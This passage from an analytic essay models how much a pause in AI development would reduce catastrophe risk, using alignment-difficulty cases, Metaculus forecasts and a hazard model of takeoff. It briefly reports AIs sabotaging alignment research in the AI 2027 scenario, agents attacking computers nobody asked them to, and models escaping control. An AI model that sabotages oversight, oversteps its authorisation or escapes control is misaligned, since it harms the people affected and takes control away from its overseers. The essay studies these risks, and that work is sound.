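The evidence has grown since, though it mostly concerns the easier end of the range. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, revisits three ways that training could produce a misaligned model. At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, would be catastrophic by itself. By November 2025, that estimate had fallen to 1–5%. The largest estimate in 2024, 20–25%, was for reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, that reward a model for gathering resources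 and power. Hubinger still considers this the most worrying of the three and says developers have barely encountered it yet.

Hubinger sees little evidence against alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme, but doubts that it is as hard as P vs NP. Transformer reports that Hubinger shares Leike's worry about overseeing systems smarter than people. Someone who in 2023 spread their probability evenly across the easy, contested and hopeless cases therefore has reason to move some of it from hopeless to easy, but not yet to dismiss the contested case.

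### Weighing the cases

The value of delay for a mixed forecast is an average. Write p for the probability of each case and V for the value of a year's delay if that case holds. Then

V = p(easy) V(easy) + p(contested) V(contested) + p(hopeless) V(hopeless).

The value of a year's delay, P(−1 < D ≤ 0), is the sum of its values in the easy, contested and hopeless cases, each weighted by that case's probability. The easy and hopeless terms are zero if alignment is already solved in the easy case and can never be solved in the hopeless one. If the gap D in the contested case is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three years, a year's delay is worth Φ(0) − Φ(−⅓), or 13.1 percentage points, in that case. Someone who gives the contested case a 30% chance should therefore value the year at 0.3 × 13.1 = 3.9 points.

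The next table compares three forecasts that all give alignment a 45% chance of coming first. In the third, the mean gap is −0.4 years, which lowers the chance of success from 50% to 45%.

| Easy | Contested | Hopeless | One year's delay (points) | Five years' delay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 3.9 | 14 |
| 45% | 0% | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 13 | 49 |

Three people with these forecasts would give the same probability of catastrophe in a survey, but the third would have good reason to campaign for a one-year pause and the second would have none. People with different probabilities of catastrophe can also value a year equally. Someone who thinks alignment is 60% likely to be easy, 30% likely to be contested and 10% likely to be hopeless puts the chance of success at 75%, yet values a year at 3.9 points, the same as the person in the first row.

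The zeros in the second row assume that delay makes no difference in the easy and hopeless cases. If "easy" instead means that alignment arrives fifteen years early and "hopeless" that it arrives fifteen years late, both with a spread of five years, a year's delay is worth 0.1 points. Moving one percentage point of probability to the contested case would more than double that.

Replacing a split forecast with one smooth curve can badly misstate the value of a year's delay. The forecast of fifteen years early or late has an average gap of −1.5 years and a standard deviation of about 16. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives almost the same chance of success, 46%, but values a year's delay at 2.5 percentage points, about 25 times the split forecast's value. This happens because the bell curve is highest near zero, and this forecaster is almost certain that the gap isn't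 near zero.

Lifland's 2022 split can't be put straight into the formula, because it divides up the successes and a delay rescues only failures. The value of a year's delay depends on how much of the 50% chance of catastrophe consists of near misses. If 40 of those 50 points are hopeless, the contested case has a probability of 50%, alignment comes first in four-fifths of it, and a year is worth 4.0 points with a spread of three years. If only 10 of the 50 points are hopeless, the year is worth 10.4. With a spread of ten years, the two values fall to 1.3 and 3.2. The original forecast doesn't settle which is right. The later drop in Lifland's probability of catastrophe doesn't either, since moving probability from hopeless to easy would leave the value of a year unchanged.

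The same delay could also be counted twice. Lifland's third kind of success already includes a slowdown, so the 50% forecast accounts for some chance that people will coordinate. An additional year would come on top of that slowdown. Someone deciding whether to bring about the slowdown itself would need to estimate how many of those 20 points would disappear without it.

Giving Anthropic's scenarios equal probability would make a year's delay worth 4.4 points if the timing in the intermediate ones is as close as in the contested case above. But Anthropic says only that enough focused work would succeed in the intermediate scenarios, not whether researchers will have time to do it. If solving alignment in such a scenario takes ten years, the case is contested only if dangerous AI is also about ten years away.

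Automated research might not make alignment quick enough to remove the contested case. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a 2026 essay, argues that AI researchers too would need enough time, however much of the work they took over. The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. A commenter on *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* defines a one-year pause as a year's worth of resources devoted to safety. This could mean stopping progress for a year while AI companies put all their resources into safety, or putting half of all computing power and researchers on safety for two years, around the point when AI fully automates AI research. A year in which everyone just waited would be worth far less than 13 points, even if the outcome was close.

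### Acting as if the outcome is close

Short delays matter mostly in the contested case, so planners may be drawn to assume that it holds. Anthropic aims its research at the intermediate scenarios because it thinks safety research is most likely to have an outsized effect there. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan goes further and recommends "playing to our outs", which means putting most effort into preparing for unlikely futures "in which we get lucky", such as one with a sudden surge of political will to slow AI down.

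This advice is sound for choosing between options that matter only in the contested case. Suppose a funder can either help secure a year's delay or pay for research that brings the alignment date forward by six months. If the outcome is close, with a spread of three years, the delay is worth 13.1 points and the research 6.6. Multiplying both by the 30% probability of the contested case gives 3.9 and 2.0, so the delay is still worth about twice as much. The funder doesn't need to know that probability, because it cancels out of the comparison.

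It doesn't cancel when the question is whether to delay at all. If a government would accept a one-year pause for a gain of at least five points, acting as if the outcome is close leads it to agree, because it expects a gain of 13 points. On the first forecast in the table, the true gain is only 3.9 points. The commenter who defines the one-year pause argues that raising the probability of very hard alignment from about 5% to 50% wouldn't change their strategy, because cutting the risk from 40% to 20% would still be a better focus than trying to reach a very low level. That may be right about priorities, but if the probabilities of the other cases shrink in proportion, the value of a year's delay falls by almost half, which could easily change whether a pause is worthwhile.

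The advice can also lead people to plan for too short a delay. The table uses the first forecast again, except that in the hopeless case alignment arrives fifteen years late, with a spread of five. It shows how many points each case contributes.

| Length of delay | From the contested case (30% likely) | From the late case (40% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.9 | 0.05 |
| 5 years | 13.6 | 0.9 |
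| 10 years | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| 20 years | 15.0 | 33.6 |

The contested case alone gives almost no reason for extending a delay beyond five years. Over twenty years, however, more than two-thirds of the benefit comes from a different case. Whether a case is contested depends on how long a delay people can arrange, so a campaigner for a one-year pause and a diplomat negotiating a twenty-year treaty should concentrate on different cases.

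An action can also help in one case and do harm in another. Anthropic trains powerful models partly because it believes that some safety problems can be studied only in them. Suppose this raises the chance of success by ten points in the contested case but lowers it by ten in the late case, by using up time in which governments could have arranged a long halt. With the same weights, it gains three points from the contested case and loses four from the late one. Critics made this objection to Anthropic's approach in 2023, arguing that rapid scaling is reasonable if alignment is easy and very dangerous if it is nearly impossible. Anthropic accepts part of the point in its own document. It directs research towards the middle of the range, but also says it should act as though it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has enough evidence that it isn't. A company can focus its effort on the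 middle cases and still limit its risks to suit a pessimistic one only if its research doesn't itself create much risk.

Finally, people can sometimes change which case they are in, because political will is partly a matter of choice even though the difficulty of alignment is not. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by how much political will they need. Its estimates of the risk of AI takeover run from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt advises most people to work on Plans C and D, which again means concentrating on the middle cases. But because the risk differs by 68 points between Plans A and E, moving just five percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut the overall risk by 3.4 points, nearly as much as the year's delay does in the first forecast. Someone who treated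 political will as fixed would miss this reduction.

### What a year of waiting could reveal

A delay also gives people time to find out which case they are in. The simplest evidence is whether anyone has solved the problem yet, but it accumulates slowly. The same forecast gives alignment a 30% chance of being easy, a 30% chance of being contested and a 40% chance of being fifteen years late. If researchers would recognise a solution but have none on the capability date, the easy case is ruled out and the contested case has a probability of 27%. Another year without a solution lowers that only to 22%, and it takes five years in total to fall to about 4%. A one-year pause that produced no solution would therefore be weak evidence that alignment is decades away.

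Deliberate tests could be faster. Researchers can build what Hubinger calls model organisms, models made misaligned on purpose to check whether researchers' methods detect and correct the problem. Suppose nobody can tell directly whether existing methods are good enough, but a year of such tests has a 50% chance of raising an alarm if alignment is far off and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm otherwise. Suppose also that a government would extend the pause by nineteen years only if this raised the chance of success by at least 60 percentage points.

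Without the tests, the extension is worth 45 points and the government refuses it. If the tests raise an alarm, the probability that alignment is fifteen years late rises from 40% to 77%, the extension is worth 69 points, and the government agrees to it. Counting both possible test results, pausing for a year and then deciding whether to extend is worth 22 points, compared with 4 for a pause that always ends after a year, so most of the first year's value comes from what people learn during it.

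That value disappears if the tests raise an alarm only 20% of the time when alignment is far off, instead of 50%. An alarm then makes the extension worth only 56 points, so the government refuses it whatever the result. The tests still provide evidence, but no possible result would change the decision, so the year is worth 4 points again.

Testing can also lower the chance that alignment comes first. A government that needed a gain of only 40 points to justify the long halt would have imposed it without any tests. If the better set of tests raises no alarm, the value of the extension falls to 36 points, so the government ends the pause. That may be the right decision, since it avoids a nineteen-year halt that would often have been unnecessary. But compared with always extending the pause, relying on the tests makes alignment 27 points less likely to come first.

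Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios may look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful AI, which is a reason to doubt that any test will be very sensitive. A pause before that point would prevent the disaster but also keep the evidence from appearing, and a year of good results from weaker models could falsely reassure people. Hubinger hopes that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will do better than watching behaviour, because a more capable model can act well in tests more easily than it can hide its thinking. If alignment proves unsolvable, Anthropic says its role would be to produce evidence strong enough to persuade the world's institutions not to build dangerous AI. A delay could then be valuable even in the hopeless case, but only if those institutions act on the evidence.

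They may have little time to do so. In *AI 2027*, as Lifland describes it in the AXRP interview, signs emerge that the leading company's AIs are sabotaging alignment research. With China only months behind, a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. Even in the ending where they slow down and survive, they don't have enough months of testing to be sure their fixes worked.

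## Forecasts of risk by year of arrival

The calculations so far have started from forecasts of two dates. A forecaster can also skip the dates and estimate directly how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived in a particular decade. Lifland's 2022 question of this kind soon moved to Metaculus, where Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) asks for a separate probability of catastrophe for each arrival period. In October 2025 the listing showed these figures:

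| AGI arrives in | Risk | Midpoint of period | Fall per year since previous midpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 50% | mid-2027 | |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | start of 2035 | 2.9 |
| 2040–2059 | 16% | start of 2050 | 0.8 |
| 2060–2099 | 15% | start of 2080 | 0.03 |

Even a perfect forecast of risk by year of arrival would not give the value of a year's delay, and one of the four figures may not be a forecast. The figures therefore do not show that a year's delay is worth about three points if AGI is close and almost nothing if it is forty years away.

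### Whether anyone forecast the 50%

The percentages are in a column headed "My Prediction", and Metaculus sets the slider to 50% for visitors who haven't made a prediction, so the 50% figures may be defaults rather than forecasts. On Tamay's question in *Ragnarök Question Series* about whether AI would be the cause of a global catastrophe, the visitor's slider was at 50% while the community forecast was 35%. The row for AGI arriving before 2025 also showed 50%, which adds to the suspicion.

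The other three figures can't be defaults, since nobody sets a default of 28%. Another Metaculus group question, about when AI will settle the site's own yes-or-no questions, has a similar layout and shows 1% for 2025, 66% for 2030 and 96% for 2050. Those are plainly somebody's forecasts, so such tables probably show the community's view. The 50% for 2025–2029 could then be real too, since a divided crowd could naturally arrive at 50%. I would still put little weight on the first slope of 2.9 points a year, because it would be 1.6 if the true figure were 40% and 4.3 if it were 60%.

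The listing doesn't give the number of forecasters either. Metaculus's question on when the first general AI system will arrive had about 1,900 in June 2026, but a conditional question with several rows usually attracts fewer. Metaculus's *FAQ* explains that the community forecast is a median that gives recent predictions more weight, and different people may have answered different rows. Scoring can't correct mistakes here. The question resolves in 2125, and because AGI can arrive for the first time only once, at most one row can ever be checked against the outcome, which isn't enough to check the slope across rows.

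Lifland's own answers fell much more slowly, from 60% for 2025–2029 to 55% for the 2030s and 50% for the two decades after that. The decline was 0.7 points a year at first and then 0.3.

### When the slope equals the value of a delay

If the alignment date A is independent of the capability date, the risk for arrival at date t is P(A > t). This risk falls with t at the rate a(t), the density of the alignment forecast. A short delay in histories where dangerous AI would arrive at t is also worth a(t) per year, so the rate at which the risk forecast falls equals the value per year of a short delay.

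Now suppose that alignment tends to come k years later in histories where dangerous AI comes one year later. Write A = kC + E, where E is independent of the capability date C and has density g. The risk for arrival at t is P(E > (1 − k)t), which falls at the rate (1 − k)g((1 − k)t). An imposed delay leaves A where it was, so it is worth the full g((1 − k)t). Therefore

slope of the risk forecast = (1 − k) × value of a short delay.

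If k is one half, a slope of 2.9 points a year means that a year's delay reduces risk by 5.9 points. If k is minus one half, the reduction is only 2.0 points. A positive k seems more natural, because slow progress on AI systems would also slow the alignment research that depends on them. But k could be negative if AGI tends to come late in histories where governments take the danger seriously, restrict AI companies and pay for alignment research. When k equals 1, the forecast is flat, but a delay may still be extremely valuable. In the earlier example where alignment always arrives six months too late, everyone would forecast a 100% risk for every decade, and a one-year delay would remove all of it.

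### What else differs when AGI comes late

The arrival date is also evidence about how AI works. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note comparing early and late arrival, gives an example. If each improvement in AI is hard to make, AGI will come later, and progress afterwards will probably be slower too. Slow progress is safer, since the main methods of preventing a takeover use weaker, trusted models to watch and constrain stronger ones. But a law that delays development for a year doesn't make each improvement harder.

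The Metaculus figures could arise solely because AGI tends to arrive earlier when improvements are easy. Suppose that the risk is 60% if improvements are easy and 15% if they are hard, whatever the date. If improvements are easy in 80% of the scenarios where AGI arrives before 2030 and in 30% of those where it arrives in the 2030s, the forecasts for the two periods will be 51% and 28.5%. The forecast risk falls by three points for each year that AGI arrives later, even though a delay would have no value.

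Another difference has the opposite effect, raising the risk forecasts for later decades. Forethought suggests that current AI may be unusually safe because it learns from human writing and so gains a good understanding of human values before developers train it to act on them. Those values would be harder to teach to a system trained from scratch to win strategy games. The later AGI arrives, the more likely it is that another method has replaced the present one. The resulting higher forecasts could hide part of the benefit of waiting.

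Some of the late forecasts also concern histories in which people deliberately delayed AI. The forum post *When you plan according to your AI timelines, should you put more* estimates that people gain more than five extra years in over 80% of the histories where they build aligned AGI, either by agreeing to wait or by using a limited AI to negotiate for time. A society that can do this is probably also good at other things that reduce risk. The low risk after 2040 would then reflect both the delay and the competence of the people who arranged it, and a year's delay that came about in some other way would not bring that competence.

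Other differences come from the passage of time alone. If full automation of AI research comes in 2035 instead of 2027, Forethought expects eight more years of progress in mathematics, security and philosophy, and governments that have grown used to working with AI. A pause would bring the same changes at about the same rate.

### An estimate of the delay itself

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), a student project by Stephen McAleese, examines how delay would change the risk from superintelligence. McAleese estimated a 50% probability that a superintelligence created in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe, and guessed that each further year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. McAleese argued that the 2022 probability must be higher than the 10% Ord had given for AI this century, because Ord's figure assumed decades of further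 safety work. It should also be lower than the 90% or more that might apply if nobody had done any safety work.

In two-date terms, this forecast gives a 50% chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have been safe, and spreads the remaining 50% evenly over the next fifty years. The risk would be about 45% in mid-2027 and 37% at the start of 2035. Research alone would lower it by one percentage point a year, a third of the Metaculus rate for the same period.

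The straight line is a guess about how several tendencies combine. Progress slows as the easy problems run out, but it speeds up as the field grows and as researchers become more confident that their experiments use the kind of AI that will matter. McAleese adds that even if progress is unpredictable, its average rate will still be linear. Any path from 50% to zero over fifty years averages one point a year, but that average doesn't determine the value of a particular year. On the earlier bell curves, a year near the middle of the alignment forecast was worth many times as much as a year at the edge.

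McAleese wanted to compare the figure with the dangers that an aligned superintelligence could remove, since people would face these for longer if the superintelligence arrived later. For this, McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as the world is exposed to it. A step risk comes once, when people make a dangerous transition such as building a superintelligence.

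Ord estimates that all natural risks together come to about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percentage points a year. He puts nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each per century. These risks add up to roughly 0.003 percentage points a year, so a one-year delay that removed one percentage point of AI risk would remove more than 300 times as much risk as it added.

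Other step risks, especially engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies, matter more to the comparison. McAleese puts these at about 8% for the century, close to Ord's figure for AI. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, still far less than one point. But the danger might be concentrated in a few years, and the comparison could be quite different if a delay moved the arrival of aligned superintelligence from before one of those years to after it.

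McAleese reasons that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough because the risks being compared differ by much more than that. This is fair for asteroids, but it leaves the value of delay anywhere from 0.1 points a year, about the same as the other step risks, to ten points a year, which few governments could ignore.

### Weighting each year by p(1 − p)

*When you plan according to your AI timelines, should you put more* proposes choosing which arrival dates to prepare for by concentrating on the futures in which people survive. It gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving within twenty years but favors planning around a date some thirty years away, on the view that survival usually requires extra time.

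A commenter objected that this gives the most weight to the years with the lowest risk, which need the least help. The commenter argued that one could just as well condition on failure, because those worlds need the work, and proposed weighting each year by the probability that AGI arrives then, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the chance of catastrophe if it does. The p(1 − p) term is largest when p is 50% and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Another reader compared this to voting, where a ballot matters most in a close election.

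The rule follows from the two-date model if the gap D has a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails. Its cumulative probability is

P(D ≤ x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/b)),

where m is the centre and b sets the width in years. (The standard deviation is about 1.8b.) The density of a logistic distribution at any point is F(1 − F)/b, where F is the cumulative probability there. At zero, F is the probability that alignment comes too late, which is p. So

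value of a short delay, per year = p(1 − p)/b.

With b = 5, a year is worth 5 points at even odds, 1.8 at a 90% risk and 0.2 at 99%. The rule leaves out b, and b matters as much as p:

| Probability of catastrophe | b = 1 | b = 5 | b = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

For deciding which arrival years to prepare for, b cancels out if it is the same for all of them. But b is probably larger for later years, because forecasts of the distant future are vaguer. On the Metaculus figures, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for 2025–2029 and 0.13 for 2040–2059, so with equal b the early period gets nearly twice the weight per unit of probability. If b is 2 years for the early period and 10 for the later one, the early period gets more than nine times the weight.

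The arrival probabilities also matter, and they keep changing. In June 2026 the Metaculus median for general AI was February 2033, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2029 to June 2041. Interpolating gives about a 30% chance of arrival before 2030, 41% in the 2030s and 29% later. Multiplying each share by p(1 − p) for its period and rescaling shifts the weight modestly towards the near future, to 38%, 42% and 20%. Under the AI Futures Project's November dates, almost all the weight is on the next few years with or without this adjustment.

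The rule fails for the split forecasts described earlier, which can have even odds but almost no chance of a close finish. A reader of the post made a similar point about the advice to focus on close calls. Which futures are close depends on the action someone is considering and on what everyone else does, so no single future is "the marginal one" for every purpose.

The Metaculus figures don't fit one logistic curve, even if we ignore the doubts about what the slope means. The fall from 50% to 28% implies a b of about 8 years, the next fall implies 21, and the last implies nearly 400. The figures fit better if about 15 points of the risk don't depend on timing. The remaining risk is then 35 points, 13 points and 1 point in the first three periods, a decline of roughly 12–16% a year. The constant 15 points could come from misuse of well-aligned AI or from alignment being impossible. But the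 better fit again depends on the doubtful 50% figure.

### The bottom of the curve

Yudkowsky calls the S-shaped relation between effort and survival the "logistic success curve". In a 2022 essay that proposed "death with dignity" as humanity's strategy, he placed humanity near the bottom of the curve, where even doubling the chance of survival adds little to it in absolute terms. He suggested measuring progress in log odds rather than probability, because the curve becomes a straight line on that scale.

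In the logistic model, each year of delay multiplies the odds of catastrophe by e^(−1/b), whatever the odds were before. With b = 5 the factor is 0.82, so a year's delay reduces odds of 99 to 1 to 81 to 1. This lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 5 points when the odds start even, although the change in log odds is the same in both cases.

For someone who starts with a 99% estimate of the risk, a ten-year delay raises the chance of survival from 1% to 7%, and reaching even odds takes 23 years. Each early year adds about 1.2 times as much to the chance of survival as the year before. For the bell curve with alignment fifteen years late, this ratio started higher, at 1.75, because the curve's tail is thinner. Log odds are a sensible measure of progress for people who would otherwise give up, but a government weighing a one-year pause should look at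 percentage points, since they measure how much the pause would reduce the risk.

### Where work against takeover does the most good

The same reasoning applies to research and funding, where people often argue for concentrating on early arrival because early scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover, so there seems to be more to gain. Forethought thinks this argument leaves out a good deal. In a note, it compares how much a given effort would achieve, which it calls leverage, if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. It concludes that work against takeover probably has the most leverage if automation is two to ten years away, with direct work best nearer two years and funding best nearer ten.

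One reason is that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and many of the people for this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six. There would also be more to spend them on, because building organisations and training researchers takes time. If progress is slower after automation, funders might be able to hire thousands of AI researchers for a long period. On a 2027 timeline, by contrast, Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in time.

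But later work has less left to achieve, because governments and other funders will have had longer to notice the danger and act, and may deal with much of it themselves. People who already know the field can start now, and many of them have influence because they work at or with the leading AI companies. That influence would probably shrink if governments took over the projects or China took the lead. Forethought accepts the case for these people focusing on short timelines.

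Two Forethought researchers separately estimated how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover, taking into account dangers such as a tiny group seizing power. Both rated the future highest if automation arrived in 2035. One estimated that it would be 29% more valuable than if automation arrived in 2027, and the other estimated 54%. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The researchers concede that they might easily have ranked the years differently on another day.

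A measure based only on the probability of avoiding catastrophe omits that adjustment, and Forethought thinks the achievable reduction in risk is probably larger on short timelines. If the Metaculus figures are right, the p(1 − p) rule also favors the early case, giving 0.25 for arrival before 2030 and 0.20 for the 2030s, a 24% advantage. But for a pessimist who puts the risk at 95% before 2030 and 75% in the 2030s, the later case has about four times the leverage. Under this rule, higher risk is a reason to concentrate on early arrival only while the risk is below about 50%.

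Likelihood can easily outweigh differences of this size, as Forethought acknowledges. Suppose a funder thinks money does 1.5 times as much good if automation arrives around 2035 as it does if automation arrives in 2027, but gives the 2035 case a 20% chance and the 2027 case a 60% chance. The 2027 case still deserves twice the weight. Forethought published its note in January 2026, so its range of two to ten years begins in early 2028. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to replace the best human researchers before then.

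## What a year's pause buys in the pacing models of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He was responding to signs that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and to an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

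The essay doesn't say by how much. A month earlier, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had offered some numbers. It describes four ways for the US government to slow AI companies down:

- Pause all work on stronger models and use the computing power to serve customers.
- Set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%.
- Let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
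- Cap the existential risk that each company may create, at perhaps 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

In the post's example of the risk cap, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to beating top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. This period, the takeoff, carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The cap reduces that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. These figures are judgments given "for the sake of example", and the post says its writers are highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

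People who favour pacing disagree about how much a short delay can do. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the right choices could make AI's risks "very small", though he still rejected a full stop or pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would gain about a year, and call that "most likely insufficient" to prevent a takeover.

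### Hazard and safety knowledge

The economist Li Gan turned the August example into a mathematical model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model follows one company through takeoff as its capability index F rises from 0 to 1. Each advance makes the next one faster, so at full speed the company takes F from 0.5 to 1 in the last three months. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger also comes in those months.

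The danger has two sources. Using a model of capability F creates a hazard of h(F) a month, since every month gives it another chance to escape control. Moving to a stronger model adds a hazard of k(F) per unit of capability gained, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. A slower company spends more months exposed to the first hazard, while its exposure to the second depends only on how far it advances.

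Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which scales down both:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of advance] × e^(−S).

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of every later model. If H is the total hazard over the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% risk corresponds to H = ln 4, or 1.386.

Now suppose the company pauses for a month and afterwards follows the path it would have followed anyway, one month late. Safety research during the pause adds m to the stock of knowledge, which removes roughly a fraction m of all the hazard still ahead, A. Meanwhile the existing model goes on creating hazard at a rate w. So

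value of a month = mA − w.

A pause is worth having when the company learns quickly, most of the danger lies ahead and its current model is fairly safe.

### How the model gets from 75% to 40%

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, so Gan worked backwards from the example. He treated the risk cap as a 12-month pause at the very start of takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual 5% of computing power and the company's stock of chips standing still. If σ is the knowledge gained each month, the pause leaves a 40% risk when

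0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511.

The first term is the hazard of waiting, which starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge grows. The second term is the hazard of the full-speed takeoff, reduced by a year's extra knowledge. The right-hand side is the total hazard that gives a 40% probability of catastrophe.

The solution is σ = 0.086, so a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Over the year, waiting adds 0.018 of hazard and the new knowledge cuts later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, for a total of 0.511, as required. At the start of the pause, a month lowers total hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, which reduces risk by about 2.9 percentage points.

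The model can't confirm that a year's pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, because both numbers are assumptions, but it can show what follows from them. With the same σ, a two-year pause would leave a risk of 18%, a three-year pause 8% and a four-year pause 5%. Even an endless pause would leave nearly 3%, from the hazard of the first model while researchers were still learning. On these numbers, Amodei's year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland is right that making it very small would take longer unless companies also put much more effort into safety. If the company moved the computing power freed by the pause into safety research, it would learn 2.16 times as fast, and a single year would leave a risk of 15%.

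Inferring the effect of a pause from that of a risk cap is questionable. According to the AI Futures Project, a cap would not only slow companies down but also reward them for using safer but less efficient designs, monitoring their AIs closely and withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. Some of the 35-point improvement comes from those measures, but Gan attributes all of it to time. If the measures provided half of the protection, the year of research would be half as productive as he assumes, and a pause without them would leave a risk of 57%.

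The group has also turned against the policy for now. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody currently knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might continue dangerous work with official approval. The 40% figure in the August example assumed a cap that worked well.

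### If safety research works better or worse than that

The productivity of safety research could easily be half or double the fitted value. The table shows the risk with and without the 12-month pause, under two assumptions about the rest of the model. In the first pair of results, the full-speed risk stays at 75% regardless of productivity. In the second, the dangers h and k stay fixed, so more productive research also makes the full-speed takeoff safer.

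| Productivity (fitted value = 1) | Full-speed risk held at 75%: risk after pause | Points gained | Dangers held fixed: full-speed risk | Risk after pause | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7% | −0.7 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 18 | 94% | 81% | 13 |
| 1 | 40% | 35 | 75% | 40% | 35 |
| 1.5 | 27% | 48 | 51% | 15% | 36 |
| 2 | 17% | 58 | 32% | 6% | 26 |

If research achieves nothing, the pause is slightly harmful, because the company keeps its first model for an extra year and learns nothing from it.

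If the full-speed risk is held at 75%, the pause becomes more valuable as research becomes more productive. Holding the risk fixed suits a comparison between people who agree that racing ahead is 75% likely to end in catastrophe but disagree about whether research would help. It also requires assuming that the underlying dangers are greater when research is more productive, because otherwise the research done during takeoff would bring the risk below 75%.

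If the dangers are held constant, the pause is worth most, about 38 points, when safety research is a quarter more productive than the fitted value. It is worth less when research is very productive or very unproductive, just as it is worth less in the easy and hopeless cases than in the contested one. Even a company at full speed does 18 months of safety work, which already removes much of the danger if research is very productive.

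A forecaster who doesn't know how productive safety research is has to average over the possibilities, which raises the value of a pause under one assumption and lowers it under the other. If half and double the fitted productivity are equally likely, and the full-speed risk is 75% either way, the pause is worth an average of 38 points, slightly more than the 35 it is worth at the fitted value. If the dangers are fixed instead, the average is only 19, because both possibilities are away from the productivity at which a pause is worth most. The second average seems better for most forecasters, since someone who learned that safety research was twice as productive as they had thought would presumably also become less afraid of a fast takeoff.

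The value of a year's pause falls almost in proportion to the chance that research achieves nothing. If there is a 30% chance that research productivity is zero and a 70% chance that it equals the fitted value, with a full-speed risk of 75% in both cases, the pause is worth 24 points.

### When to pause

A 12-month pause can be worth 35 points or do serious harm, depending on when it begins. This table uses the fitted productivity and the usual safety effort.

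| Start of pause (months into takeoff) | Hazard of waiting when the pause starts (per month) | Risk after pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 40% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 43% |
| 12 | 1.8% | 52% |
| 15 | 5.1% | 67% |
| 17 | 18% | 90% |

Waiting six months to begin loses only three points. After a year the value drops quickly, and from month 15.9 an extra month of pause adds more danger than it removes. About two-thirds of the full-speed hazard still lies ahead at that point, so research could still reduce plenty of it, but the pause keeps the company's current model in use, and that model already creates a hazard of about 8% a month. Putting the freed computing power into safety research postpones the turning point only slightly, to month 16.7, while giving all the computing power to customers brings it forward to month 14.8.

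This result depends on the company keeping its latest model running. If it could switch the model off or return to an older one, waiting would have a much smaller downside, and a late pause could still be worthwhile. The AI Futures Project says that after catching a model doing something obviously misaligned, people would want to withdraw it until they had good safeguards. Gan's pauses don't allow for such a withdrawal.

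The AI Futures Project also thinks that time is worth more late in takeoff, because smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. Amodei rejected a slowdown in 2023 for a similar reason, comparing research on the models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Gan tests the idea by letting safety research become three times as productive by the end of takeoff, and by letting half the knowledge gained on the first model become useless by the time the last one arrives. All these pauses move the freed computing power into safety research, and all start from a full-speed risk of 75%.

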